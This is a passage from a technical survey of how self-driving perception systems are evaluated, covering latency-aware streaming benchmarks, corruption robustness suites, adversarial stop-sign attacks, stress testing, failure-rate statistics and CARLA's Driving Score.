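| Same detector, streaming | 701 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector (RetinaNet) on small images | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium-speed detector (Mask R-CNN) | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Mask R-CNN with waiting | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| Mask R-CNN with waiting and forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same on larger images | 93 ms | 17.8 |

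HTC's boxes were at least 0.7 seconds old. RetinaNet met a common rule of thumb for real-time systems by processing every frame before the next one arrived, but it ran at such a low resolution that it scored zero on small objects. Mask R-CNN was too slow to process every frame, yet it scored twice as high as either of the others. Detectors have become much faster since these tests, but the reasons for the differences still apply.

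Forecasting helped more than any other change. The system linked each object's boxes over time, estimated its motion with a Kalman filter (a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements), and moved the box to where the object should be now. This took less than 2 ms. Because forecasting made up for some of the delay, the best setting was now one that took 93 ms per frame and produced more accurate boxes. Simulating unlimited GPUs raised the score only to 20.3, because more GPUs let a system work on several frames at once but don't shorten the time each frame takes.

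Surprisingly, a detector can sometimes reduce the delay by waiting for a new frame. Frames arrive every 33 ms, and Mask R-CNN finishes the first one at 57 ms. If it immediately starts on the frame that arrived at 33 ms, it will finish at 113 ms. If it waits 10 ms for the next frame, it will finish at 123 ms. The scoring program doesn't use either result until 133 ms, so waiting provides a result based on a frame that is 33 ms newer.

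With these timings, waiting reduces the average age of the output from about 102 to 83 ms. Part of that gain comes from checking the output only when a frame arrives. If the program checked at random moments, the average age with waiting would be 90 ms, which is still an improvement.

### When the delay varies

By 2022, some accurate detectors could process each video frame before the next one arrived, but their output was always one frame late. In *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a detector to predict the boxes for the next frame, which raised streaming AP by 4.9 points. Their extended version, *StreamYOLO* (2022), added a score that covers several driving speeds, because the scene changes more during the same delay when the car is moving faster.

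A detector trained to predict one frame ahead will be wrong if processing takes longer than one frame. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *DaDe*, list several reasons why it might, including waiting for a slower sensor and sharing a processor with other models. Heat can also slow the processor, and on their test computer the processing speed dropped to 70% at 90 °C. They created delays by running up to three models at once:

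| Average delay | StreamYOLO, streaming AP | DaDe, streaming AP |
|---|---|---|
| About 24 ms | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| About 40 ms | 29.1 | 29.8 |
| About 63 ms | 25.7 | 27.2 |

DaDe measures the current delay and adjusts how far ahead it predicts, but it recovered only a small part of the loss at the longer delays. A test at the shortest delay alone would have shown no difference between the two detectors, because both usually finished each frame before the next one arrived.

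### Streaming tests in three dimensions

The standard nuScenes annotations are half a second apart, too far apart to distinguish a delay of 100 ms from one of 300 ms. *Are We Ready for Vision-Centric Driving Streaming Perception* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore increased the rate from 2 to 12 annotations a second. It interpolated each object's position between the existing labels and used a lidar detector to fill in objects visible at only one end of the gap. This method may favour simple forecasts, because interpolated objects move in straight lines at constant speed between the original labels.

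Their benchmark, ASAP, tests camera-based 3D detectors on different GPUs. Three of the detectors had the following mAP:

| Detector | Offline | RTX 3090 | RTX 2070S | GTX 1060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 0.415 | 0.310 | 0.233 | 0.074 |
| BEVDepth | 0.348 | 0.323 | 0.306 | 0.226 |
| BEVDet | 0.308 | 0.289 | 0.284 | 0.254 |

Of the three models, BEVFormer ranked first offline but last on the slowest GPU, where it processed only 0.3 frames a second. BEVDet, which ranked last offline, was first on that GPU.

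Wang and colleagues also found that a streaming test can make velocity estimates look better than they are. nuScenes measures velocity error only for boxes that match a real object. When boxes arrive late, those around fast objects no longer match, so the average covers mostly slow or stationary objects. ASAP avoids this by taking the velocity error from the offline test.

ASAP uses a fixed processing time for each detector and GPU. In *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a benchmark with random delays. It also uses nuScenes data with 12 annotations a second. After the model finishes a frame, the benchmark queries it for the objects' positions at several moments until the next output is due. The model has to answer immediately.

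Random delays also make the frames a model processes unevenly spaced. A model that combines information from several frames may then misjudge how far objects have moved if it was trained on evenly spaced ones. Peng and colleagues built a detector called LASP that accounts for the actual time between frames. It also predicts a path for each object and, once the delay is known, uses the corresponding point on that path.

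They tested several ways of dealing with the delay on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles:

| Method | mAP |
|---|---|
| Reuse the latest boxes unchanged | 0.304 |
| Train the model to predict a fixed time ahead | 0.314 |
| Move each box at its estimated velocity | 0.331 |
| Use an accelerated version of the model (3.4 frames a second) | 0.334 |
| Full LASP method | 0.353 |

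Moving the boxes at their estimated velocities helped almost as much as speeding up the model, and it takes very little computation. On the Orin, LASP also beat StreamPETR, an existing detector that scored 0.299, even though LASP processed slightly fewer frames a second (1.8 against 2.1). On an RTX 3090, where there was less delay to compensate for, LASP's lead was smaller (0.403 against 0.391).

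Researchers have since applied the same idea to other sensors and tasks. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) proposes a streaming version of HOTA for drone video whose frames are so large that each takes seconds to process. HOTA is a tracking score that gives equal weight to finding objects and keeping their identities consistent. *Bend the Clock* (2026) trains a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images, to predict where objects will be when its output is ready.

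### A score for a detector or for a computer?

A streaming score describes a detector running on a particular computer and software. Tanaka and colleagues at the self-driving software company TIER IV measured how much these matter with a simpler score called latency-aware AP. They move each predicted box forward by its estimated velocity times the latency, move the real object forward by its true velocity times the latency, and then compute AP as usual. This works with ordinary nuScenes annotations, but it scores each output only at the moment it arrives, not as it ages.

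They compared TransFusion-L, which uses only lidar, with BEVFusion, which also uses cameras. Both ran on the same RTX 3090, first with the standard PyTorch software and then with TensorRT, which accelerates models on Nvidia GPUs:

| Detector | Ordinary mAP | Latency-aware mAP, PyTorch | Latency-aware mAP, TensorRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion-L | 64.3 | 53.6 (80 ms) | 64.3 (9 ms) |
| BEVFusion | 68.4 | 49.2 (119 ms) | 68.0 (20 ms) |

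The cameras improved accuracy, but with PyTorch the extra latency outweighed the gain. With TensorRT, BEVFusion was ahead again. A developer who tested only the PyTorch versions could have rejected the detector that would work better in the finished car.

The same trade-off applies to the amount of input data. Combining nine lidar frames instead of three raised the ordinary mAP of another detector, CenterPoint, from 52.5 to 56.3, but lowered its latency-aware mAP from 50.3 to 43.7 because the additional points took longer to process.

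Li and colleagues think this dependence on hardware is appropriate because a robot's perception depends on the computer it carries. But it makes published results hard to compare, and *SPARK* notes that researchers rarely measure runtimes on identical hardware. One solution is to simulate the computer by assigning each part of the system a runtime, which also lets developers estimate scores for hardware they don't have. But the assigned runtimes need to reflect what else the computer is doing. BEVFormer's streaming mAP fell by 38% when Wang and colleagues ran ten image classifiers on the same GPU. They recommend testing on the chips that cars use.

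### Does the delay matter for driving?

A car closing at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m in 100 ms whether it is 20 or 60 m away, so a 3D streaming score treats both cases alike. The effect on braking is very different. Kaul and colleagues' braking formula includes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and an extra 100 ms of latency raises this to 0.4. For a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary object, the required deceleration would change as follows:

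| Range | 0.3-second reaction | 0.4-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 7.3 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² |
| 60 m | 2.0 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |

Forecasting can restore the streaming score, but it doesn't remove the delay. A model can predict the position of a car it has already seen, but not of a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van. With a delay of 200 ms, it might miss her in only two or three of the 240 frames in a 20-second recording, which would barely affect the average.

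The direction of the error also matters. A late box places an approaching car too far away, which is dangerous, and a departing car too close. Tanaka and colleagues account for direction with a separate score, planning-aware AP, which rejects a box if its nearest surface is more than 0.5 m too far away.

The paper tested planning-aware AP by giving a planner the true objects with added errors and letting it drive in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives. Shifting objects 0.6 m further away reduced the driving score from 0.928 to 0.858 if the objects were within 20 m, but only to 0.925 if they were beyond 20 m. The paper says planning-aware AP reflects this difference, but the two AP values were almost identical, at 24.7 and 25.0. The score does distinguish boxes that are too far away from boxes that are too close.

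The same simulation suggests that moderate latency alone may do little harm on average. A delay of 100 ms reduced the driving score only from 0.928 to 0.927, and even 500 ms reduced it to 0.898. An error of 7.5 degrees in the objects' headings, with no delay, lowered the score more, to 0.854. These are averages for one planner with otherwise perfect perception, so they could hide rare situations in which a 100 ms delay prevents the car from stopping in time.

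A slower, more accurate detector also doesn't always lead to better decisions. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* compared the same detectors at low and high image resolution. When the higher resolution changed a braking controller's or planner's performance, it made it worse 34% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the planner. The comparison ignores the age of the output, and accounting for it would usually make the slower setting's results worse.

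## How are rare conditions and rare failures tested?

Streaming and detection scores are averages over recordings of mostly ordinary driving, so a failure as rare as the one behind Zoox's smoke recall barely affects them. Testers therefore have to make rare conditions more common in their tests than they are on the road. They can alter ordinary recordings to imitate bad weather and faulty sensors, collect unusual scenes, deliberately try to fool the detector, or search a simulator for events that lead to a crash. These tests don't show how often a failure would happen in normal traffic, which still takes a very large number of miles of driving to measure.

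### Damaging clean recordings

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test images damaged by 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, each at several levels of severity. Researchers train a model on clean images, then measure how much worse it does on the corrupted ones. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the idea to object detectors and found that performance dropped severely across a broad range of them.

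Driving needs other kinds of damage as well, because a car has several sensors and they move. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, defined 27 corruptions with five severity levels each and applied them to three driving datasets. The nuScenes version is called nuScenes-C. The corruptions fall into five groups:

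- weather, meaning snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight;
- sensor faults, such as noise, missing lidar points or a lidar that sees only part of its surroundings;
- motion, such as blurred images or fast-moving objects that smear the lidar points;
- objects with unusual shapes or surfaces;
- misalignment, where the lidar and cameras disagree about position or time.

One of the motion corruptions imitates a fault in the software that corrects lidar points for the car's own movement. A lidar making 20 sweeps a second takes 50 ms for each sweep, and a car travelling at 15 m/s moves 75 cm in that time, so the software has to shift the points to compensate. Dong and colleagues add small random errors to the car's recorded position and heading, which makes the correction inaccurate.

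Other suites cover different sensors and tasks. *RoboBEV* (2023) initially tested 26 detectors, most of them camera-only, on eight kinds of image damage. These include "camera crash", which removes two, four or five of the car's six camera views. *Robo3D* (2023) covers lidar, with corruptions such as wet ground, missing beams and a switch to a sensor with fewer beams. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) damages lidar and camera data together. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) tests models that draw a map of the road as the car drives.

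### How is robustness scored?

Dong and colleagues average a detector's score over all corruptions and severities, then calculate the relative corruption error:

relative corruption error = (clean score − average corrupted score) / clean score

BEVFusion, which uses lidar and cameras, scores 68.5 mAP on clean nuScenes data and averages 61.0 on nuScenes-C, a relative corruption error of 11%. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, falls from 41.7 to 22.8, an error of 45%. The two averages cover different sets of corruptions, because a detector without lidar can't be tested on lidar noise. Dong and colleagues therefore advise comparing different kinds of detector one corruption at a time.

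The full version of RoboBEV, by Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, uses two scores based on NDS. The resilience rate is the average corrupted NDS divided by the clean NDS. The corruption error compares how far a detector falls short of a perfect NDS with how far a baseline detector, DETR3D, falls short on the same corrupted data. Two of the detectors show why a tester needs both:

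| Detector | Clean NDS | Resilience rate | Average corrupted NDS | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 70.8% | 0.299 | 100.0 |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 55.0% | 0.299 | 100.0 |

DETR3D and Sparse4D perform equally well on damaged images, and Sparse4D performs better on clean ones. DETR3D still has a much higher resilience rate, because the rate measures the share of its clean score that a detector keeps on damaged images. A detector with a low clean score can therefore have a high resilience rate. The highest rate in the main comparison, 76.9%, went to a detector with a clean NDS of only 0.262.

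NDS also understates the effect of losing a sensor. DETR3D kept 68% of its NDS in the camera crash test, even though the test removes 61% of the camera views on average. Half of NDS comes from errors measured only on matched boxes, so objects that the detector misses entirely don't count toward those errors.

Average precision (AP) can also hide missed objects when bad weather lowers a detector's confidence scores. Suppose fog halves every score. AP stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores, but a car that discards boxes below 0.3 would lose every object that used to score between 0.3 and 0.6. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that research on bad weather usually reports AP or mAP rather than results at the threshold a car would use, and investigates whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather could recover the missed objects.

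### Which corruptions do the most damage?

The table gives mAP on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five severity levels. The first three columns of results come from Dong and colleagues. The last column is for RoboDistill, a newer lidar and camera detector that Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*.

| Corruption | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) | RoboDistill (both) |
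|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 | 68.0 |
| Fast-moving objects | 20.2 | 44.3 | 51.6 | 58.9 |
| Faulty motion correction | Not tested | 11.0 | 27.6 | 48.3 |
| Lidar sees only part of the scene | Not tested | 20.8 | 27.2 | 47.3 |
| One sensor delayed | Not tested | Not tested | 49.0 | 59.9 |

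Weather has almost stopped being a problem for the 2026 detector, at least in this synthetic form. Faulty motion correction and a restricted lidar view still cost it about a third of its mAP. (The motion figure needs some caution, because the paper lists the same number for a second dataset on which Dong and colleagues did not define this corruption.)

The severity levels have no physical units, as Song, Liu and colleagues point out, so level 3 snow doesn't correspond to any particular snowfall. Motion faults would have ranked lower if Dong and colleagues had chosen smaller motion errors, so the ranking doesn't show that a motion fault is more dangerous than snow. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), which tests driving models that combine vision and language, gives fog settings of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. If these are attenuation coefficients per metre, the usual parameter in lidar fog simulation, they correspond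 to visibility of roughly 600, 150 and 50 m, which a developer can compare with weather records.

The effect of a corruption also depends on the training data. In synthetic snow, PointPillars, the lidar detector from the original nuScenes results, fell from 78.4 to 36.5 on KITTI, an older dataset recorded mostly in clear weather, but only from 27.7 to 27.6 on nuScenes. Dong and colleagues think the detectors trained on nuScenes were more robust because that dataset already includes bad weather. The benchmarks' different matching rules may also contribute, since KITTI requires 0.7 IoU for cars, which makes a slightly misplaced box much more likely to count as a miss.

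For the same reason, RoboDistill's results in the table probably overstate its robustness. Song, Liu and colleagues pretrained its image encoder on driving images damaged with the benchmark's own corruption types. On KITTI, that pretraining raised its AP in synthetic rain from 56.8 to 86.8, although part of the gain came from seeing more driving images. When Xie, Kong and colleagues trained BEVFormer on their own benchmark's corruptions, its NDS in snow rose from 0.186 to 0.381, while its score with missing cameras hardly changed. They consider such training improper for anyone reporting results on their benchmark, since the test is supposed to show how a model performs in conditions it wasn't trained on. *RESBev* (2026) addresses this by training on five disturbances, including fog, and reporting separate results for five others, including snow and darkness.

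### When a sensor fails

Adding a sensor doesn't always provide a backup. Xie, Kong and colleagues took a version of BEVFusion trained on both lidar and cameras, and removed all lidar points outside a 90-degree wedge in front of the car. Its mAP fell from 0.685 to 0.079, even though all six cameras still worked. A version trained on cameras alone scored 0.356. The combined model depended so heavily on lidar that it couldn't make good use of the images. Removing the cameras instead reduced mAP only to 0.625.

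Damaged data from a sensor can also hurt a model more than having no data from it. With darkened images, the combined model scored an NDS of 0.679, while a version trained only on lidar scored 0.693. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) proposes repairing damaged sensor data before an existing detector combines it. One variant raised a detector's AP on KITTI by 20.1 points in snow, 19.7 in rain and 16.2 in fog.

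Calibration errors give less consistent results. In *GraphBEV++*, Song, Jia and colleagues (2026) list road vibration, unstable mountings and poor synchronisation among the causes of misalignment between lidar and camera data. They report that their method beats BEVFusion by 8.3% in mAP under the misalignment noise that Dong and colleagues proposed. Yet in the results of Dong and colleagues, spatial misalignment lowered BEVFusion's mAP only from 68.45 to 68.39, so a more robust method would have almost no lost accuracy to recover. The discrepancy may arise because two different detectors are called BEVFusion, or because the amount of noise differed. On KITTI, the same type of corruption cut the AP of another lidar-camera detector from 85.9 to 43.0.

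### Does synthetic weather predict real weather?

Real test data is preferable, but there isn't much of it. Foggy Driving, a commonly used set of foggy street scenes, contains 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. Larger collections exist, but as Dong and colleagues note, researchers recorded them in different cities with different vehicles and sensors, so the weather may not be the cause of a lower score.

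*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models' average scores on synthetic corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a collection of real street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The correlation was very strong, and the paper concludes that researchers do not need to photograph bad conditions. In a related analysis in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), scores on synthetic snow correlated strongly with ACDC scores, but scores on synthetic fog and brightness correlated only weakly. Both analyses concern semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, rather than 3D detection.

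The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Better models tend to do better on every test, so scores on any two tests usually correlate. Dong et al. and Xie, Kong et al. both found that a detector's score on clean data predicts much of its score on corrupted data. To show that synthetic fog adds information, researchers would have to compare models with similar clean scores and check whether those that handle synthetic fog better also handle real fog better. The weak correlation for fog makes that less likely.

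Xie, Kong and colleagues tried two other checks. They first compared the distribution of pixel values in synthetic and real images and found similar trends. But their results show that this comparison is a poor guide to detection performance, because motion blur barely changes the distribution and still causes large losses. The second check was more informative. They trained a detector on synthetically darkened daytime images and tested it on real night scenes, where this training raised NDS from 0.085 to 0.125, an improvement of 46%. The original detector scored 0.387 on daytime scenes, so the synthetic darkness closed only about 13% of the gap between day and night.

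Dong and colleagues say that results on their synthetic weather are consistent with results in real bad weather, but they acknowledge that real conditions often combine several problems. Their suite has no smoke or standing water, the hazards behind the 2026 Zoox and Waymo recalls, so a good result in synthetic fog may be a poor guide to how a model performs on a road full of smoke, fire engines and hoses.

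A car could slow down in bad conditions if its software detected that the images were poor, but image quality is hard to measure too. *DRIVE-C* (2026) trained a model to estimate how degraded an image was. The model's average estimate of degradation rose steadily with severity for only 6 of 12 corruption types. It worked well for motion blur and underexposure but hardly responded to snow.

### Unfamiliar objects and scenes

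Bad weather makes familiar objects harder to see. Other failures happen in clear weather because the training data contained nothing like the object or the road layout. Some datasets test whether models flag such objects as unknown. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) does this for individual pixels. *CODA* (2022) tests detectors on about 1,500 real scenes with unusual objects, and standard detectors had an average recall of at most 12.8% on these objects.

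Datasets like these show that a model has a weakness, but not how often that weakness matters. Their creators choose scenes for their difficulty, so the error rate on them does not indicate the error rate per mile.

Highway work zones may contain only familiar objects, but in an unfamiliar arrangement. For *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded 32 km of driving through and around a German construction site, by day and by night, with six cameras and a lidar. Annotators labelled about 227,000 boxes in over 12,000 frames. The team also built a simulated version with six work-zone layouts, such as a closed lane or traffic crossing to the opposite carriageway. Each layout comes in two versions, one with a clear approach and one with a vehicle ahead that hides the signs. The signs and markings can follow any of six international standards.

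They then trained three detectors on different combinations of data and tested all of them on the real work zone. The general driving data came from a car with a matching sensor layout, which rules out one common reason for poor results. The table shows daytime scores, using a version of NDS out of 100 that omits velocity and attributes:

| Training data | CenterPoint (lidar) | PETR (cameras) | BEVFusion (both) |
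|---|---|---|---|
| General driving | 55.8 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| Simulated driving | 18.4 | 4.3 | 19.1 |
| Real work zone | 79.4 | 43.5 | 76.6 |
| Real work zone and general driving | 79.7 | 47.4 | 81.3 |
| All three | 80.8 | 52.3 | 85.0 |

BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar data, did far worse in an unfamiliar scene than the lidar-only detector when it was trained only on general driving data. Yet combining sensors made detectors more robust on nuScenes-C, which tests them on corrupted data. Robustness to corrupted data therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to an unfamiliar scene. Simulation was useful alongside real data but a poor substitute for it.

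The benefit of real work-zone data is probably smaller than the table suggests. All the recordings come from one construction corridor, which Xie, Rößle and colleagues describe as the dataset's main limitation. They divided the 19.3 km of daytime driving into 50 clips of about 390 m each and spread the clips across the training and test sets. A detector trained on the work-zone data was therefore tested on stretches of road neighbouring those in its training set, with the same barriers. Testing at a second site would show how well it generalizes to other work zones.

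The dataset's nine classes include barriers but not signs, so a detector could get a perfect score on it without being able to read any signs. In one group of the incidents behind Waymo's 2026 construction-zone recall, cars drove past ramp closure signs.

The team also tested whether their simulated objects help with US work zones, using ROADWork, a real dataset. A model trained only on the simulation reached an AP of 5.7, which is poor but higher than the 0.2 to 4.2 scored by three general-purpose models meant to recognise objects without specific training. Training on real ROADWork images gave 38.0, and adding the simulated ones raised this to 43.2.

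### Do attacks on a detector change what the car does?

Researchers have designed printed patterns that make a detector miss a stop sign or report something that isn't there. They often measure a pattern's success by the share of frames in which the detector is wrong, but the detector processes many frames, taken at different distances, as a car approaches a sign.

Suppose that a pattern has a 90% chance of hiding a stop sign in each of 100 frames, and that the frames are independent. If the car remembers a sign after a single detection, the chance that it misses the sign in every frame is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. If it accepts a sign only after four detections in a row, it will probably miss the sign. An attack with a given success rate per frame can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on how the car's software uses detections.

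In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested representative stop-sign attacks from earlier research on complete simulated driving systems. None of the attacks made the vehicle break traffic rules as intended, but violations became much more common when the team redesigned the attacks with the whole vehicle in mind. Testers can therefore infer little about road safety from an attack's success against a detector alone, or from the older attacks' failure to cause violations. The distances at which the detector fails, and how the tracker handles the remaining detections, matter more than the detector's average performance over frames.

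### Searching for failures

A simulator can try far more situations than a tester could write by hand, but random trials mostly produce uneventful drives. Adaptive stress testing replaces random trials with a search. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Koren and colleagues (2018) applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The loop works as follows:

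1. The tester defines a failure, such as a collision, and the disturbances that the search may use. These might include a pedestrian changing speed or an error in the pedestrian's measured position.
2. The tester also supplies a probability model that states how likely each disturbance is in normal driving.
3. At each timestep, the search algorithm picks a disturbance. The simulator applies it, the driving software responds, and the scene moves on.
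4. At the end of the run, the algorithm receives a score. A run that ends in failure scores higher the more probable its disturbances were. A run without a failure gets a penalty, which is smaller if the car came close to one.
5. The algorithm uses the score to choose better disturbances in the next run, and the process repeats.

The search returns the most probable of the routes to failure it has found. This is much more useful than an arbitrary crash, because a simulator can always produce a crash by making a pedestrian run into the side of the car.

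The search's result depends on the probability model in step 2. Suppose position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and a crash requires an error of 0.9 m for ten frames in a row. If the model treats each frame's error as independent, this sequence is about 10^20 times less likely than one with no error, and the search will avoid it. If the error instead comes from a bias that lasts for all ten frames, the sequence is only about 90 times less likely. A search with the wrong model may reject a realistic failure and report an unrealistic one instead.

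### Realistic errors for the simulator

Perception error models are meant to supply realistic error probabilities. To build one, a tester runs the real detector on labelled recordings and logs its errors, along with conditions such as distance, occlusion and the result in the previous frame. A statistical model trained on these logs generates similar errors in simulation. The simulator takes its own perfect list of objects, removes or shifts some of them according to the model, and passes the result to the planner. It doesn't have to produce images or lidar points, so it can run many more trials. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2020) proposed tests of this kind to determine whether a perception system is good enough for its planner.

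The simplest model with memory needs only two probabilities, the chance of losing an object that was visible in the last frame and the chance of finding it again. Both models below miss an object in 10% of frames:

| Model | Chance of losing the object | Chance of finding it again | Average gap | Share of gaps lasting 10 frames or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 90% | 1.1 frames | 1 in a billion |
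| Persistent errors | 2.2% | 20% | 5 frames | 13% |

At ten frames a second, a ten-frame gap lasts one second. A simulation with independent errors would practically never include such a gap, however many trials the tester ran. Estimating the second model requires labels at the detector's frame rate, so the original nuScenes labels are too sparse.

A good error model can reproduce common errors accurately, but it is less reliable for the rare errors that the tester most needs it to reproduce. It has few examples of those, and none of errors that the recordings did not contain. It may also treat errors on different objects as independent, even though glare or a calibration fault can affect several objects at once. So a failure found with an error model needs checking. The tester can look for similar errors in the fleet's recordings, or recreate the scene with real sensors and the real detector.

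The number of failures a search finds isn't a failure rate, because the search creates them deliberately. In simpler tests that draw disturbances at random, testers can correct for the extra failures. Suppose a simulator makes long detection gaps 100 times as common as they are in reality, and 50 of 1,000 trials end in a crash, each involving one such gap. Each crash then counts as a hundredth of a crash, for an estimated rate of 0.5 per 1,000 trials. This method, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but the estimate depends on knowing how common long gaps really are.

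### How many miles would be enough?

Road driving avoids all these assumptions about weather, errors and probabilities, but requires a huge distance. If failures happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

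*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a fleet would need to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If no one died, the fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 mph (40 km/h). A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

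Fleets can now drive those distances. Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, and its total has grown since. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. A fleet of 3,800 cars, about the number in Waymo's flooding recall, would cover 275 million miles in two years if each car drove 100 miles a day.

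Estimating the rate of more common events takes less driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work with Waymo's data, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found substantially fewer crashes involving injuries. This is good evidence of how the cars performed overall in those cities, but weaker evidence of how they will perform after the next software release, in a new city or on faster roads. The calculation assumes a constant rate, but new software can change the rate. Waymo's school bus problem, for example, began when the company released a new prediction method.

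Crash rates also can't isolate perception, because the planner, the remote staff and other drivers all affect them.

### Dividing the work between tests and roads

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part of the system has broken down, such as when a detector works as designed but can't recognise a person in heavy smoke. (Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed processor.) Under ISO 21448, developers identify the conditions that trigger the hazard in each known hazardous scenario, then test the sensors, the software and the whole vehicle against them. To find unknown hazardous scenarios, they use methods such as long road tests and randomised simulation. Developers have to define an acceptable level of risk and justify the amount of testing that supports it, as the standard sets no universal mileage target.

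Measuring how often a rare condition occurs separately from how often the software fails in it can reduce the road driving needed. Suppose a car meets heavy smoke once in every million miles, and a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the software fails in no more than 1% of these encounters. That takes about 300 encounters without a failure, or 300 million miles of ordinary driving. A test track or simulator could provide 300 encounters in days. Multiplying the 1% failure rate by the rate of encounters on the road would then give at most one smoke-related failure per 100 million miles.

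Developers still need road data to measure how often cars encounter smoke, and to learn that smoke is a condition they should test. The 300 tests count as 300 separate tests only if they vary as much as real smoke does, because repeating one plume 300 times would show only that the software can handle that plume.

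## How does a closed-loop driving test work, and where does it mislead?

In a closed-loop test, the software under test drives the car, usually in a simulator. The result then depends on how realistic the simulator is, and on scoring rules and control code unrelated to perception.

### One step of the loop

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced the open-source simulator that Schreier and colleagues used to test their detectors. As *CARJAN* (2025) explains, a server program draws the scene and calculates the physics, while a client program controls the road users. In a typical set-up, the following happens 20 times per simulated second:

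1. The server renders the images and lidar points that the car's sensors would record from its current position.
2. The perception model, planner and controller process this data in turn, ending with commands for steering, throttle and braking.
3. The server moves the car forward by 0.05 seconds. It also moves the other road users, who may react to what the car has just done.
4. The server renders the scene from the car's new position, and the loop starts again.

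Simulated time is separate from real time. The example result in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* covers 85.6 seconds of driving that took 21.0 seconds to run. If the simulator waits for the software at every step, a slow detector is not penalized unless the tester adds the detector's delay to the simulation.

### Errors that grow and errors that fade

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and makes a new plan every half second. One plan points 1 degree too far to the left, so the car is 13 cm off-centre when it makes the next one. The table shows its distance from the lane centre in three cases:

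| Later plans | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further error, and each plan removes half the offset | 13 cm | 7 cm | 3 cm | 2 cm | 1 cm |
| Same error every time, but each plan removes half the offset | 13 cm | 20 cm | 23 cm | 24 cm | 25 cm |
| Same error every time, plus 30% of the current offset | 13 cm | 30 cm | 52 cm | 80 cm | 118 cm |

Replanning absorbs the error in the first case and limits it in the second, but in the third the error compounds. A car 1.8 m wide has 85 cm to spare on each side of a 3.5 m lane, so it crosses the line just after two seconds. Errors can compound like this when a model has learned only from human drivers who stay near the centre, because it has had little training on views from anywhere else. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar drift that ends with the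 car off the road.

An open-loop test would not distinguish these cases by their outcomes. Every frame was recorded from the human driver's position, regardless of the model's output, so the test never includes the view from 50 cm off-centre.

### CARLA's Driving Score

On CARLA's public leaderboard, cars have to follow set routes through simulated traffic. The main metric, the Driving Score, is the average of a car's scores on all routes. The score for each route is the share of the route that the car completed, multiplied by an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation.

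| Route | Completion | Infraction penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The scoring program multiplies each route's completion by its penalty and then averages the results, which gives a Driving Score of 0.55, or 55 on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100. Multiplying the average completion by the average penalty would incorrectly give 0.60.

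In version 2.1 of the leaderboard, the penalty is

penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

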